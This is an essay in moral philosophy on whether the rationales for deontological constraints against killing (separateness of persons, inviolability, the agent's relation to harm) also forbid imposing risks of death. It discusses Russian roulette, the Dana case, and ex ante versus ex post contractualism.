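# Whether the reasons for constraints on killing extend to imposing risks of death

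## Constraints on killing and the question risk raises

In moral philosophy, a constraint is a rule against treating people in a certain way that holds even when breaking it would produce more good. Killing is the usual example. Suppose a surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them all. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon may not kill the healthy patient, though refusing means four more deaths. Theories that include constraints are called deontological. Their main rival is consequentialism, which judges acts only by their outcomes.

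Philosophers have offered three main rationales for the constraint on killing, which they usually test on cases in which the victim is sure to die. But ordinary activities such as driving a car or running a factory give other people only a small chance of death, and usually nobody dies. It is much less settled whether the reasons that forbid killing also forbid imposing a risk of death. Lazar remarks in *Duty and Doubt* that deontologists have been slow to address decisions under risk and uncertainty.

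Constraints need not be absolute. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) note in *Deontological ethics* that Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, while other deontologists allow a constraint to be broken when nothing else will avert a catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* calls the more permissive view threshold deontology, on which an agent may not, for example, torture one innocent person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand. Nobody has a convincing account of where the threshold lies. The argument about risk requires only the weaker claim that a constraint can hold even when breaking it would do modestly more good.

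### One killing to stop two others

Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, imagines an agent, A1, who could kill a victim, P1, and so set off a chain of events that would keep two other people, A2 and A3, from killing victims of their own, P2 and P3. Intuitively, A1 still may not kill P1. We can't explain this by saying that a killing is a much worse event than a death from disease, as we perhaps could in the surgeon's case, where disease would kill the five.

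A1 is considering a minimising violation, which means breaking a constraint once to prevent more breaches of the same constraint. Samuel Scheffler, the philosopher who did most to make the ban on such violations look puzzling, built it into his definition of a constraint, which Portmore quotes in *Consequentializing Constraints*. Scheffler defines a constraint, roughly, as a restriction that one sometimes may not violate even where the violation would minimise total violations of that same restriction and have no other morally relevant consequences. The last condition excludes other benefits and harms, so that only the killings are compared.

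A rule against killing one person even to prevent more killings looks irrational. If killing is what matters, two killings are worse than one, and anybody who cares about killing should want fewer of them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick gave the name "utilitarianism of rights" to the view that rights violations should be minimised. On that view, an official could punish a man he knows to be innocent in order to calm a mob that would otherwise violate more people's rights. Nozick rejected it. He took rights to be side constraints, limits on what anyone may do to a person in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of fewer violations. Scheffler asks how it can be rational to forbid an objectionable act that would minimise the number of equally objectionable acts. Philosophers call this problem the paradox of deontology.

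Lippert-Rasmussen (1999), in *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?*, gives a decent reply to the charge of irrationality. He points out that the charge assumes the rule against killing gives each of us the goal of minimizing killings. The rule instead forbids an act, and anyone who refrains from the act has fully complied. He adds that constraints even forbid killing one innocent person now to reduce the number of people one will kill later, which would make no sense if the rule gave each of us the goal of minimizing our own killings.

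This refutes the claim that constraints are inconsistent, but it does not provide a rationale for them. Someone can accept that the rule against killing sets no goal and still ask why morality should contain such a rule, when more killings seem plainly worse than fewer.

A rule is agent-relative if it forbids each agent to do an act herself, without requiring her to minimise how often anyone does it. So A1 must not kill P1, even to prevent A2 from breaking the same rule by killing P2. An agent-neutral rule would give every agent the same aim, such as minimising the number of killings.

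Some philosophers think it is a mistake to call constraints agent-relative. Philosophy News' *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* cites a formula from Tom Dougherty on which each agent should ensure that no one kills to prevent more killings by others. Everybody then has the same aim, and a bystander should hope that A1 refrains. On the alternative view, a deontologist would never push a man off a footbridge to save five people, but would encourage somebody else who was about to do it. The blog behind that post, Philosophy, et cetera (2021), draws the awkward conclusion that deontologists must prefer five killings to one killing that prevents five. Dougherty's formula also raises the original puzzle again for preventive killings, since one of them might stop two others. On either formulation, A1 may not kill P1 to reduce the number of killings, but it is unclear whether this prohibition extends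 to imposing risks of death.

### Three rationales

The separateness of persons is the idea that one person's gain does not compensate for another person's loss, because they live separate lives. P2 and P3 would survive if A1 killed P1, but their survival would not compensate P1.

Inviolability is a moral status that consists in what others may not do to a person, even for a greater good. Frances Kamm, its best-known defender, argues that if morality permitted killing P1 to save P2 and P3, all three would be less inviolable, whether or not anyone ever acted on the permission.

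The remaining rationale is based on the agent's special relation to harm she causes. If A1 kills P1, that death is her doing in a way that the deaths of P2 and P3 would not be, and each person has to answer for her own conduct before managing other people's.

Separateness and inviolability are victim-focused rationales because they justify the constraint by facts about the person the act would wrong. The appeal to the agent's relation to harm is agent-focused. The two kinds can overlap. For example, Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, defends an agent-focused justification based on the agent's relation to her would-be victims. The distinction still matters when death is uncertain. A victim-focused rationale must then rest on facts about a person who may well come to no harm, and an agent-focused rationale must rest on what the agent has done, even though she may not have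 caused a death.

### Roulette and toast

Imposing a risk on someone means acting in a way that raises their probability of harm. The risk is pure if the harm does not occur and the person never learns of the danger.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, opens with the standard example. A puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the head of B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and B sleeps on. B has lost nothing, but A's act still seems to violate B's rights in particular. No amount of enjoyment could justify it. B or a passer-by could justifiably have used even extreme force to stop it, and the state may punish A.

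In Smith's contrasting example, A makes toast, which slightly increases his neighbour B's risk of dying in a fire. The added risk is tiny, at least on the order of one in billions. A's only reason for making toast is that he likes it, but that reason is sufficient, and nobody may use force to stop him.

A constraint that extends to risk must forbid playing Russian roulette on a sleeper but permit making toast. This is difficult because nearly everything people do carries some risk to others. Shelly Kagan used that fact to object to constraints, arguing that if a rule against harming people also covers acts that merely risk harming them, it threatens to forbid all of ordinary life. Maheshwari (2024) observes in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* that this "problem of paralysis" arises only if the wrongness of harming someone bears on the wrongness of risking it. Limiting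 the constraint to risks above a certain size doesn't solve the problem, because a revolver picked from a very large set of mostly empty ones could impose less risk than a toaster, and playing roulette with it on a sleeper would still be outrageous.

There are two ways to argue that A may make the toast. One is to deny that A acts against B's rights. The other is to say that A infringes B's right, by acting against it, but does not violate it, because A has sufficient justification. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, gives the example of a man who suddenly needs a drug to live and takes a little from an absent neighbour's ample supply. He infringes the neighbour's property right and owes compensation, but does not violate the right. McCarthy holds that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, however small, and that everyday activities permissibly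 infringe it because it takes very little good to justify so slight a burden. Smith finds it jarring that a wish for toast could justify infringing a right.

### Whose probability?

The roulette case also shows that "a one in six risk" can mean more than one thing. Suppose the cylinder has stopped but A has not yet pulled the trigger. The objective chance of a shot depends only on how the world is, and since the bullet is either under the hammer or not, that chance is approximately one or zero. A's evidence supports a probability of one in six. A's credence, or degree of confidence, might differ from both, for example if he has convinced himself without any grounds that the gun always jams.

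If only objective chance counted, most games of Russian roulette that end harmlessly would turn out to have involved no risk by the time the trigger was pulled, and there would be almost no cases of pure risk. Maheshwari reports the common judgement that an agent can act wrongly by imposing a risk relative to his beliefs or evidence even when the objective risk is zero. But if only the agent's credence counted, he could make his conduct permissible by reasoning badly about the danger. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, John Oberdiek takes risk to depend on the evidence, for roughly these reasons. He holds that people must take reasonable care to find out the relevant facts before acting, so sincere belief is not enough, though they need not know everything. He argues against Judith Jarvis Thomson, who looks to the facts as they actually turn out.

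This literature usually treats risk as evidence-relative probability. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, says that many moral theories tie what is permissible on the evidence to the size of the risk an agent imposes, though she thinks they should not. Evidence-relative probability raises a problem for victim-focused rationales, because if the risk lies in the agent's evidence, it is not obvious that anything has happened to the sleeper. Steuwer, in *One by one*, instead counts only objective risk when deciding how far to discount a possible harm.

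### Dana

The rationales can support different conclusions in the following case. Five strangers are each about to expose some other person to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, for no good reason. Owen can stop all five, but only by exposing Dana to an equal risk. Dana has not agreed to this and will not find out unless it kills her. The 1 in 1,000 figure is both the probability Owen's evidence supports and his credence. Exposing Dana is his means of stopping the strangers, just as killing P1 was A1's means of stopping the other killers.

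If Owen refuses, the chance that at least one of the five people dies is just under 0.5 percent, assuming the risks are independent. If he goes ahead, the chance that Dana dies is 0.1 percent. If every 1 in 1,000 risk were instead a certainty, this would be a case of one killing to stop five, which the constraint forbids. At 1 in 1,000, many people will feel much less sure, and their doubt could be about either of two questions that are easy to confuse.

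One question is whether there is a constraint against imposing risk at all. We can isolate it by replacing the strangers with loose rocks above a path. Five hikers then face the same 1 in 1,000 risk from nature, and Owen can remove it only by exposing Dana to risk. If there is such a constraint, lowering the total danger does not by itself justify his act.

The other question, for which the strangers matter again, is whether such a constraint, if there is one, is agent-relative. Someone might hold that imposing a risk wrongs its victim and is worse than the same danger from falling rocks, and conclude that such wrongs should be minimized. That person would tell Owen to go ahead, since one imposition is fewer than five. This view is Nozick's utilitarianism of rights with a right against risk added. An agent-relative constraint would forbid Owen to expose Dana to the risk, whatever the strangers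 are about to do.

The roulette case supports a yes to the first question but provides almost no evidence on the second. The marks Smith lists concern enjoyment, defensive force and punishment, and none involves an agent who imposes a risk to prevent more such risks. McCarthy's theory does not settle the second question either. He says the good must be greater than the burden on the right-holder, probably much greater, but he does not claim to know how much is enough. Sparing five people the same risk that Dana would bear may or may not meet that standard.

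### Two routes to a constraint on risk

A defender of constraints who wants to protect Dana can apply one of the three rationales directly to risk. He must then show that the exposure itself, even when she comes to no harm, sacrifices her for others, lowers her status, or puts Owen in the wrong relation to her. Maheshwari calls accounts of this general type isolationist, because they explain why risking harm is wrong separately from why causing it is wrong. Some say that risk is itself a harm, and others say that it narrows a person's safe options or subjects her to another's power.

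Alternatively, risk may inherit the constraint on killing. Maheshwari defends a version of this view, called unificationism, on which purely risking an act is wrong because the act is wrong, other things being equal, even if the act never happens. Most people would say that playing Russian roulette on a sleeping man was wrong because he could have died. Risking an act also seems worse when the act itself is worse. As Maheshwari concedes, this pattern gives unificationism only limited support, because someone who thinks risk is itself a harm can also say that graver risks are graver harms. Her stronger argument concerns risks that exist only relative to the agent's evidence. These risks do not affect the victim's interests, so they are hard to count as harms, yet imposing them can clearly be wrong.

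Inheriting wrongness is not enough to defend Dana, though. Maheshwari's account yields a pro tanto wrong, meaning a reason against the act that other reasons may outweigh, and the five people Owen could spare might well outweigh it. The constraint on killing also resists minimising, and a defender of Dana needs that feature to carry over too.

A mining example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the choice between accounts of risk matters. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a blast in a nearby mine has some chance of saving them. In one version, the blast might knock a bystander into the trolley's path, so that his body stops it. In the other, it might divert the trolley onto a siding where one man stands. Most people think that one may deliberately divert a trolley in this way but may not push a man in front of it. If the morality of imposing a risk depends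 on the act risked, one blast could be permissible and the other not, even though each gives one man the same chance of death. On an account based only on how much danger each man bears, the blasts could not differ in this way.

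## Separateness of persons: is someone exposed to risk sacrificed for others?

Suppose a child has a painful disability, and the only treatment requires her family to move to the city. She will lose her friends and the countryside she enjoys, but she will flourish more in the long run. Steuwer opens his thesis with this case and thinks the parents may move if the later benefits outweigh the earlier losses. Now suppose the disabled child would get the treatment, but her healthy sister would lose the friends and the countryside. The parents can no longer decide just by comparing the benefits with the losses, because they fall on different children.

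John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), accused utilitarians of ignoring the distinction between persons. Utilitarians are consequentialists who want to maximise total well-being. A prudent person accepts a loss today for a larger gain next year, and Rawls thought utilitarians extend that reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person. Nozick used the same idea to support his side constraints. He argued that there is no social entity that could make a sacrifice for its own greater good, only individual people, so if we make one of them bear a loss for the rest, we use him for their benefit.

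The argument goes like this:

1. If one person bears a loss and later enjoys a greater gain, the gain can compensate her, because both fall within her life.
2. If the gain goes to other people, no life contains both the loss and the gain.
3. So the gain does not compensate the person who bears the loss, however large it is.
4. So anyone who imposes the loss on him for the sake of that gain uses him for other people's benefit.

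A consequentialist can accept almost all of this, including that nothing compensates P1 if A1 kills him to stop A2 and A3. But if A1 refuses, P2 and P3 die, and nothing compensates them either. Somebody suffers an uncompensated loss whatever A1 does, so the lack of compensation can't settle what A1 should do.

Alastair Norcross, a consequentialist, has argued that the charge of ignoring separateness is not a distinct objection but a combination of more familiar ones, chiefly an objection to aggregation (adding up the gains and losses of different people). He also doubts that many of us really object to aggregation. We accept speed limits that we know will lead to some deaths, in return for convenience for many drivers.

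Norcross is right that separateness by itself mostly bears on aggregation, but it still has content. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses a case of T. M. Scanlon's in which a worker called Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. We can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. Most people think we should rescue Jones. The viewers' annoyance may add up to more than his pain, but no viewer suffers anything like what Jones suffers, and separateness explains why that matters.

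C. S. Lewis took the separateness of persons too far when he argued that two people with toothache do not make a pain twice as bad, since nobody feels the double pain. He concluded that there can never be more suffering than the most one person can suffer. Few philosophers agree, and many instead accept partial aggregation, on which enough lost limbs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can.

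Whether someone is used depends on what the agent does to him as well as on how losses and gains fall across lives. The earlier steps therefore can't establish that a person who suffers an uncompensated loss is used, and the ban on committing one violation to prevent more depends on that claim.

The argument also assumes that somebody bears a loss. When A1 kills P1, P1 bears the loss, which is death. When Owen exposes Dana to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, she will probably survive. If she does, it is hard to see what she has sacrificed, unless the exposure itself is a loss.

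### Is exposure itself a loss?

Most philosophers who debate this use Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes the claim that risk has harmful consequences from the claim that being at risk is already a harm. The first claim can't show that Dana is harmed, because she won't find out about the risk and so won't lose sleep, buy a new lock or move house.

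In 2003, the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued that risk is itself a harm. According to Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, she holds that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that anyone who inflicts such a risk damages that interest and so lowers the victim's welfare. She also argues that we prefer not to face a chance of harm, and that it is bad for us when our preferences are thwarted. Finkelstein is referring to objective risk.

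Stephen Perry, a philosopher of tort law, denies that risk is a harm. An essay in Lex Loci (2013) gives his argument from full information. In a deterministic universe, somebody who knew all the facts would know whether a given exposure was going to injure the victim. The only setback would be the injury, if there was one, so having been at risk would not be a further harm. Perry also points out that people can prefer almost anything, including a risky state of affairs, so risk would harm only those who happened to mind it.

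Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, agrees with Perry's conclusion but thinks these arguments are too quick. If our welfare depends on our desires, we should expect different things to harm different people. And a person can know all the facts that bear on a choice before she makes it without knowing how things will turn out. Bowen imagines wanting a slice of cherry pie while having an allergy that flares up half the time. Even someone who knew everything about the allergy would still face a 50 percent risk.

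Bowen's own objection seems to me much stronger. If a man wants it to snow only so that he can go skiing, the snow does him no good if he doesn't go. The desire not to be at risk looks similar. We don't want to be at risk because we don't want to be hurt, and if we are not hurt, we have got what we wanted. Bowen allows that somebody might want to avoid risk for its own sake. But then the risk in a game of Russian roulette would harm only sleepers with this unusual desire, and it is plainly wrong to play it on anyone.

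Rowe raises a different difficulty, about when the harm happens. Beth has a lottery machine that will fire a gun at Adam, who knows nothing about it, if ball number 13 comes up. She presses the start button and twenty balls begin to tumble. If the risk harms Adam, the natural answer is that it starts to harm him when she presses the button. But suppose a perfect predictor can tell at that moment that number 13 won't come up. Someone who was looking after Adam's interests and knew of the prediction wouldn't pay anything to stop the machine. Rowe concludes that the tumbling balls do not set back Adam's interests.

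Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that the example contains no risk. He treats objective probability as the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows as much about the relevant facts as anyone possibly could. If a perfect prediction is possible, the probability that Adam gets shot is zero from the start. If it isn't possible, Adam does face a risk, and his guardian might reasonably pay to remove it. Stefánsson compares risk to temperature, which also depends on facts outside anyone's mind. A heatwave can make it unsafe to go running whether or not the runner has looked at the thermometer.

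This answers Rowe's puzzle about timing, but I doubt that it gives Finkelstein what she wanted. Stefánsson shows that objective risk could interfere with an interest, but we still need a reason to think that people have an interest in safety beyond their interest in not being hurt. Bowen's point about the snow applies to safety as well. The reply also doesn't cover someone who was in danger only relative to the evidence. Zhou, who defends a desire-based account close to Finkelstein's in *Undesirably risky affairs*, admits that it conflicts with the dominant view.

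Oberdiek's account does not depend on the victim's desires. He starts from Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of acceptable options. If Beth lays a trap on a path, Adam loses the option of walking there safely, even if he never goes near the path or hears of the trap. Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk likewise removes some of a person's safe options, and so diminishes her autonomy without touching her.

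The trap is a good example because it is really there. But Oberdiek also counts risks that exist only on the evidence. In Rowe's example, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, reasonably believing that she has loaded one live round when she has in fact loaded a blank. On the evidence, Adam faces a one in six risk. But he could sit safely on his bench all afternoon, so it is hard to say which option he has lost.

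Some victims have no options to lose when the risk is imposed. Bowen points out that the sleeper in the roulette case isn't choosing anything while the gun is at her head. She would lose all her future choices if the gun fired, but it doesn't, and a risk of losing them is not the same as losing them. Babies and people with advanced dementia can't lead autonomous lives in Oberdiek's sense, yet playing roulette on them is no better than playing it on anyone else. Dana also loses no options, unless Owen's act makes a particular place or activity dangerous to her. If the 1 in 1,000 risk is the same wherever she goes and whatever she does, it doesn't narrow the range of things she can do.

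Bowen has one more argument, which applies to every version of the claim that risk is a harm. Suppose one person faces a 50 percent risk of electrocution, another faces a 25 percent risk, and both are electrocuted. Suppose also that the electrocution counts as a harm of 100 and the risks as harms of 50 and 25. If the risk is a harm on top of the injury, the totals are 150 and 125, yet it seems obvious that the two victims have suffered equally. Finkelstein replies that when the injury occurs, it absorbs the harm of the risk. Both totals are then 100, but the same injury has made one victim worse off by 50 and the other by 75. Bowen can't see why that should be so, and no good explanation is available.

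For unnoticed risks, Oberdiek's account works for traps and other dangers that actually take away a safe option. Finkelstein's works, at most, for objective risks to people who want safety for its own sake. Neither covers the ordinary case, in which someone is unknowingly exposed to a risk and nothing happens. Accounts on which risk offends a person's dignity or security, such as Adriana Placani's and Lazar's, are better understood as claims about status. If a person like Dana has lost nothing, then being exposed to risk is not in itself a sacrifice, and she has no loss that other people's gains fail to compensate.

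### A million small complaints

Separateness may still matter before anybody has lost anything, because an agent who imposes a risk has to decide whether the act is justifiable to the people it might kill. Scanlon's contractualism, the best-developed theory of this kind of justification, holds that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In practice this often means comparing the strongest individual complaint against each option. Complaints aren't added together across people, which is why contractualists side with Jones against the football viewers.

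When outcomes are uncertain, we have to decide whether to discount people's complaints by the probability of harm. On the ex ante view, a person's complaint depends on her prospects before the outcome is known, so a one-in-a-million chance of death gives her about a millionth of the complaint she would have against certain death. On the ex post view, complaints depend on what people end up suffering, so someone who dies has a full complaint, however unlikely it was that she would be the one to die.

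Suppose a million people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. The chance that all of them survive is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37 percent. So the chance that at least one person dies is about 63 percent, the chance that at least two die is about 26 percent, and the chance that at least three die is about 8 percent. The expected number of deaths is exactly one.

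We can compare this with Dana's risk and with a case in which the million people share a single risk, such as a gas that will almost certainly disperse but will kill them all if it doesn't.

| | Risk to each person | Chance that somebody dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million people, independent risks | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 63% | 1 |
| A million people, one shared risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |
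| Dana alone | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |

Suppose an official has to choose between exposing Dana and exposing the million to independent risks. If we compare individual complaints ex ante, Dana's is a thousand times stronger than anyone else's, and the official should expose the million. He will then probably kill somebody, although exposing Dana would almost certainly have killed nobody. If we compare complaints ex post, the likely death among the million grounds a much stronger complaint than Dana's unlikely death, and he should expose Dana.

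My reaction is that he should expose Dana, and I expect most readers to agree. But there are good reasons for the ex ante view, versions of which Johann Frick and Aaron James defend. One reason is that with enough traffic, construction and air travel, deaths are practically certain, and if each of those deaths grounds a full complaint in advance, it is difficult to justify any of these activities.

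Frick also argues from the case of a single person. If we may give one child a vaccine with a tiny risk of a fatal reaction, because the vaccine is a good bet for her, it seems that we may give it to a second child in the same position, and a third. None of the children competes with any other. Yet on the ex post view, the programme must become impermissible at some number of children. It is hard to believe that adding one more child, for whom the vaccine is an equally good bet, could have that effect.

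Steuwer uses this dependence on numbers to make a sharper objection. Suppose a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger, and a chemical would neutralise it but expose each of them to a one in forty million risk of death. If the state decides for all forty million Californians, the chance that somebody dies is about 63 percent. If Santa Barbara County decides for its own 450,000 or so residents, the chance is only slightly over 1 percent. On the ex post view, each county could be permitted to release the chemical while the state is not, although every resident faces the same risk either way. Steuwer asks whom the state would be wronging. Nobody has a complaint against their own county, and it would be odd if someone gained a complaint merely because the state made the decision instead.

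### The doomed and the luckless

The ex ante view has trouble with cases in which it is already settled who would die, but nobody knows who that is. Steuwer takes an example from Michael Otsuka. A government can avert a disaster in two ways. In the first, Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, will lose his leg. The second will release dust over California, where exactly one of forty million residents, nobody knows which, has a genetic predisposition that makes the dust fatal. Given what we know about each named Californian, each has a one in forty million risk of death and so only a trivial complaint. The ex ante view therefore implies that we should spare Bob's leg and let the Californian die.

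Frick thinks that if it is impossible or too burdensome to find out who will die, we should treat the case as one of many discounted complaints. Steuwer thinks this confuses whether an act is justifiable to someone with whether we can deliver the justification to them. The Californian with the predisposition is a particular person who is certain to die if the government releases the dust. She therefore has a full complaint against death, which defeats Bob's whether or not we can identify her.

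Steuwer then changes the case so that a giant roulette wheel, whose outcome is not yet determined, will pick one Californian to die. When the government acts, it is certain that someone will die, but no particular person is certain to die. "The person the wheel picks" describes different people in different possible futures, and Steuwer holds that we can't owe a justification to a compound of different people. Each Californian can complain only of a one in forty million risk of death, so on this view the government may spin the wheel to spare Bob's leg.

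On Steuwer's view, which he calls objective ex ante contractualism, we discount a complaint by the objective risk and not by our ignorance. He thinks this captures the difference between a victim who was doomed and one who was merely unlucky. We can tell the unlucky victim that she had an excellent chance of escaping, whereas the doomed victim never had any chance.

Steuwer supports the distinction with a story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. At an Allied air base in the Second World War, pilots had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. A rejected plan would have spared half of them and sent the other half out with more bombs and too little fuel to return. Steuwer adds that we would find the plan just as objectionable if every pilot took off not knowing whether his plane had enough fuel to return. From each pilot's point of view, the plan would cut the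 risk of death from 75 to 50 percent, and it would also reduce the expected number of deaths. Steuwer thinks the plan is objectionable because some of the pilots would be certain to die from the moment they took off. Nir Eyal has suggested instead that it is wrong because the commanders, rather than the enemy, would be killing the pilots. Steuwer replies that his reaction would be the same if a saboteur had drained the fuel and the commanders could call the planes back. I share that reaction only in part. It seems worse to send the planes out than to fail to recall them, which suggests that Eyal has identified some of what is wrong.

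Steuwer's distinction requires objective chances strictly between zero and one, which may seem impossible if physics is deterministic. He answers that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. We can choose to flip a coin but not to flip it with a force of exactly 0.18346 newtons, so at the level of the choices open to us the chance of heads is a half. He thinks deaths from traffic and air travel are chancy in this sense, while a death from a hidden allergy is not. He accepts the implication that the same vaccine, with the same death rate, could be permissible if its victims die from random mutations and impermissible if they die from a genetic predisposition.

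His view is difficult to apply to Dana. In the dust case we know that somebody has the predisposition, so we know that somebody has a full complaint, even though we don't know who. Suppose Owen's act will kill Dana only if she has a rare allergy, and the probability that she has it, on his evidence, is 1 in 1,000. Then his act will either kill her or pose no danger to her, and he can't tell which. We can say that she has a full complaint if she has the allergy and none if she doesn't, but Owen still won't know what to do. The natural solution is to discount her complaint to a thousandth of its full strength, but then we are discounting by ignorance after all.

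### Francis against both views

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, rejects both the ex ante and the ex post view. Against the ex ante view, he imagines a chancy lottery that will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so if such small complaints are irrelevant next to a complaint against certain death, we should save Ted. Francis finds this incredible, and he increases the numbers until we would be saving Ted's left hand while a trillion people die.

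Steuwer answers that describing the choice as one life against many already assumes the ex post perspective. Before the draw, he says, there are only small risks to very many people, and none of them would be permitted to save herself from so small a risk if that meant somebody else losing a leg. He adds that at some number of expected deaths we may have to depart from contractualist morality, as deontologists already say about constraints. Francis replies that it is also a fact that 800 people will die, and that pointing this out doesn't beg the question. I agree with Francis. A threshold would help Steuwer avoid the implication about a trillion deaths, but it would be strange to need one to prefer saving 800 people to saving one.

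Frick tries to avoid the problem by adopting pluralism, on which individual complaints are only one part of morality. We also have reasons to promote people's well-being, and these can favour the 800. Francis objects that these reasons can't simply add up, or we would have to prevent enough headaches instead of a death. He argues that they need their own limits on aggregation, and he doesn't see why we would still need the complaints once we had worked out those limits.

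His argument against the ex post view is that it fails to respect the separateness of persons, as its defenders intend it to. Suppose that ninety-nine million people must each hold one ticket in a lottery of a hundred million tickets, and that the holder of the winning ticket will die. We can either stop the lottery or prevent ninety-nine million other people from each breaking a finger. On the ex post view, because there is a 99 percent chance that someone will die, we should treat the case as though one person faced near-certain death, and broken fingers don't count against that. Now suppose that only Bill has a ticket, so his risk of death is one in a hundred million. Here we may clearly prevent the broken fingers instead, since we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital at a comparable risk to pedestrians. But Bill's risk is the same in both lotteries. If his complaint rules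 out preventing the broken fingers in the first lottery but not in the second, its force depends on how many other people are at risk, and the ex post view is no longer assessing people one by one.

The ex post theorist might say that whoever is going to die has the strong complaint. Francis argues that nobody has it. Bill has only a weak complaint when he is the only ticket holder, and adding others changes nothing about him. The same is true of each of the other ticket holders, and nobody else could have the strong complaint.

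Francis wants to keep complaints ex ante without ignoring the 800. He notices that by a strong complaint we may mean one that adds a lot to the total, one that can make weaker complaints irrelevant, or one that stronger complaints can't make irrelevant. On his view, a complaint about a small risk of death has little power to make others irrelevant, because the expected loss is small, but no other complaint can make it irrelevant, because what is at stake is a death. The New Yorkers' small complaints therefore count against Ted's and add up to more than his. In the choice between Dana and the million, the million's complaints add up to a thousand times hers, so the official should expose Dana.

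A drawback of this view is that enough migraines can outweigh the death of one Californian whom a lottery will pick at random. Francis accepts this, and he supports it with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. Air pollution kills millions of people a year, and on a rough estimate the manufacture of these systems accounts for somewhere between 100 and 330 of those deaths. Few people think it obvious that we must stop making them. If the factories were certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy every year, it would seem much more plausible that we must stop.

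I think Francis has the stronger argument, because he can explain why the official should expose Dana and doesn't have to invent a person to complain on behalf of the million. It is less clear that he has defended the separateness of persons as Rawls and Nozick understood it, because when the competing harms are all risks of death, he tells us to minimise expected deaths, as a utilitarian would.

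### What Dana can claim

On any of these views, Dana can complain that Owen exposes her to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, even if he never harms her. That risk is not trivial. By comparison, Steuwer cites an American's lifetime odds of being struck by lightning as a little over 1 in 180,000. Owen can't justify the risk to Dana by citing a large total benefit to others if each person's benefit is trivial. For example, he may not expose her to it so that ten million people can watch the end of a football match.

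Unlike the football viewers, the five people Owen could protect from the strangers each have a complaint exactly as strong as Dana's, because each faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Neither Steuwer nor Francis objects to adding up complaints of equal strength. If only the strength of the complaints matters, Owen should expose Dana, whether the danger to the five comes from strangers or from falling rocks.

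The low probability isn't the cause of this problem, because the comparison of complaints, as it stands, doesn't yield the constraint on killing even when the victim is sure to die. If every 1 in 1,000 risk of death becomes a certainty, there are five complaints against death on one side and one on the other, so the comparison implies that Owen should kill Dana.

A defender of the constraint will say that complaints differ in kind as well as in size. Steuwer himself remarks that a complaint against being used as a mere means seems stronger than a complaint against not being saved. That would give Dana's complaint extra weight, perhaps enough to outweigh five equal risks from falling rocks. But it would not clearly support the constraint when the danger comes from strangers who are about to use their victims, because each of the five victims could then make the same complaint as Dana, with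 the same extra weight.

To block the exchange, the defender has to point out that the five have that complaint against the strangers, whereas Dana has it against Owen. This is a good point, and it would apply to a risk of death as well as to a killing. But it concerns who does what to whom, not whose life contains the loss, and Dana and the five are separate people in exactly the same way. Even Steuwer, whose entire thesis concerns separateness, gives constraints an agent-focused justification.

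## The inviolability argument against killing one to save more

P2 and P3 can complain of being killed just as strongly as P1 can, so the strength of these complaints doesn't explain why A1 may not kill P1 to save them. Frances Kamm rejects the obvious alternative explanation, that A1 would be doing the killing. In an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality*, she supposes that she has set a bomb that will kill five people and can now stop it only by killing somebody else. All of the killings would be hers, so if she only had to minimize her own killings, she should kill the one. She thinks she still may not. An agent-focused theorist can answer that the rule concerns what she does now, but Kamm looks to the victims for an explanation instead.

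### How a permission lowers everyone's status

Kamm published the argument in an article in 1992 and developed it in *Morality, Mortality* (1996) and *Intricate Ethics* (2007). Applied to A1's choice, it goes roughly like this:

1. A person's inviolability consists in what others may not do to her, even for a greater good. It does not depend on what anyone actually does to her.
2. She has this status simply as a person, so every other person has it to the same degree.
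3. If A1 may kill P1 to stop the killings of P2 and P3, then it would be equally permissible to kill P2 or P3 if either of them were in P1's place.
4. So a permission to kill P1 would make everyone less inviolable, including the two people it saved.
5. If A1 may not kill P1, and A2 and A3 go ahead, P2 and P3 die. But their killers act wrongly, so P2 and P3 are as inviolable as they ever were.
6. Other things being equal, more inviolable beings are more important beings.
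7. So a morality that forbids A1 to kill P1 gives everyone a higher status than one that permits it, and A1 can't serve that status by killing P1.

Premise 1 treats inviolability as a status, not a condition. Locking a man in a room takes away his freedom, but killing him does not make him violable. *Discerning Subordination and Inviolability* (Richardson 2008) quotes Kamm's 1992 article on the loss of this status: "It is the permission, not any actual violation of persons, that makes this so."

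Numbers can still matter on Kamm's view. If we can rescue either one person or five others from being killed, without harming anybody, she thinks we should rescue the five. Voorhoeve suggested to her that caring about rights might be like caring about friendship, since a good friend doesn't drop one friend to make time for two new ones. She thought the comparison failed because in cases like the rescue, where we don't have to mistreat anyone, we should protect as many people's rights as we can.

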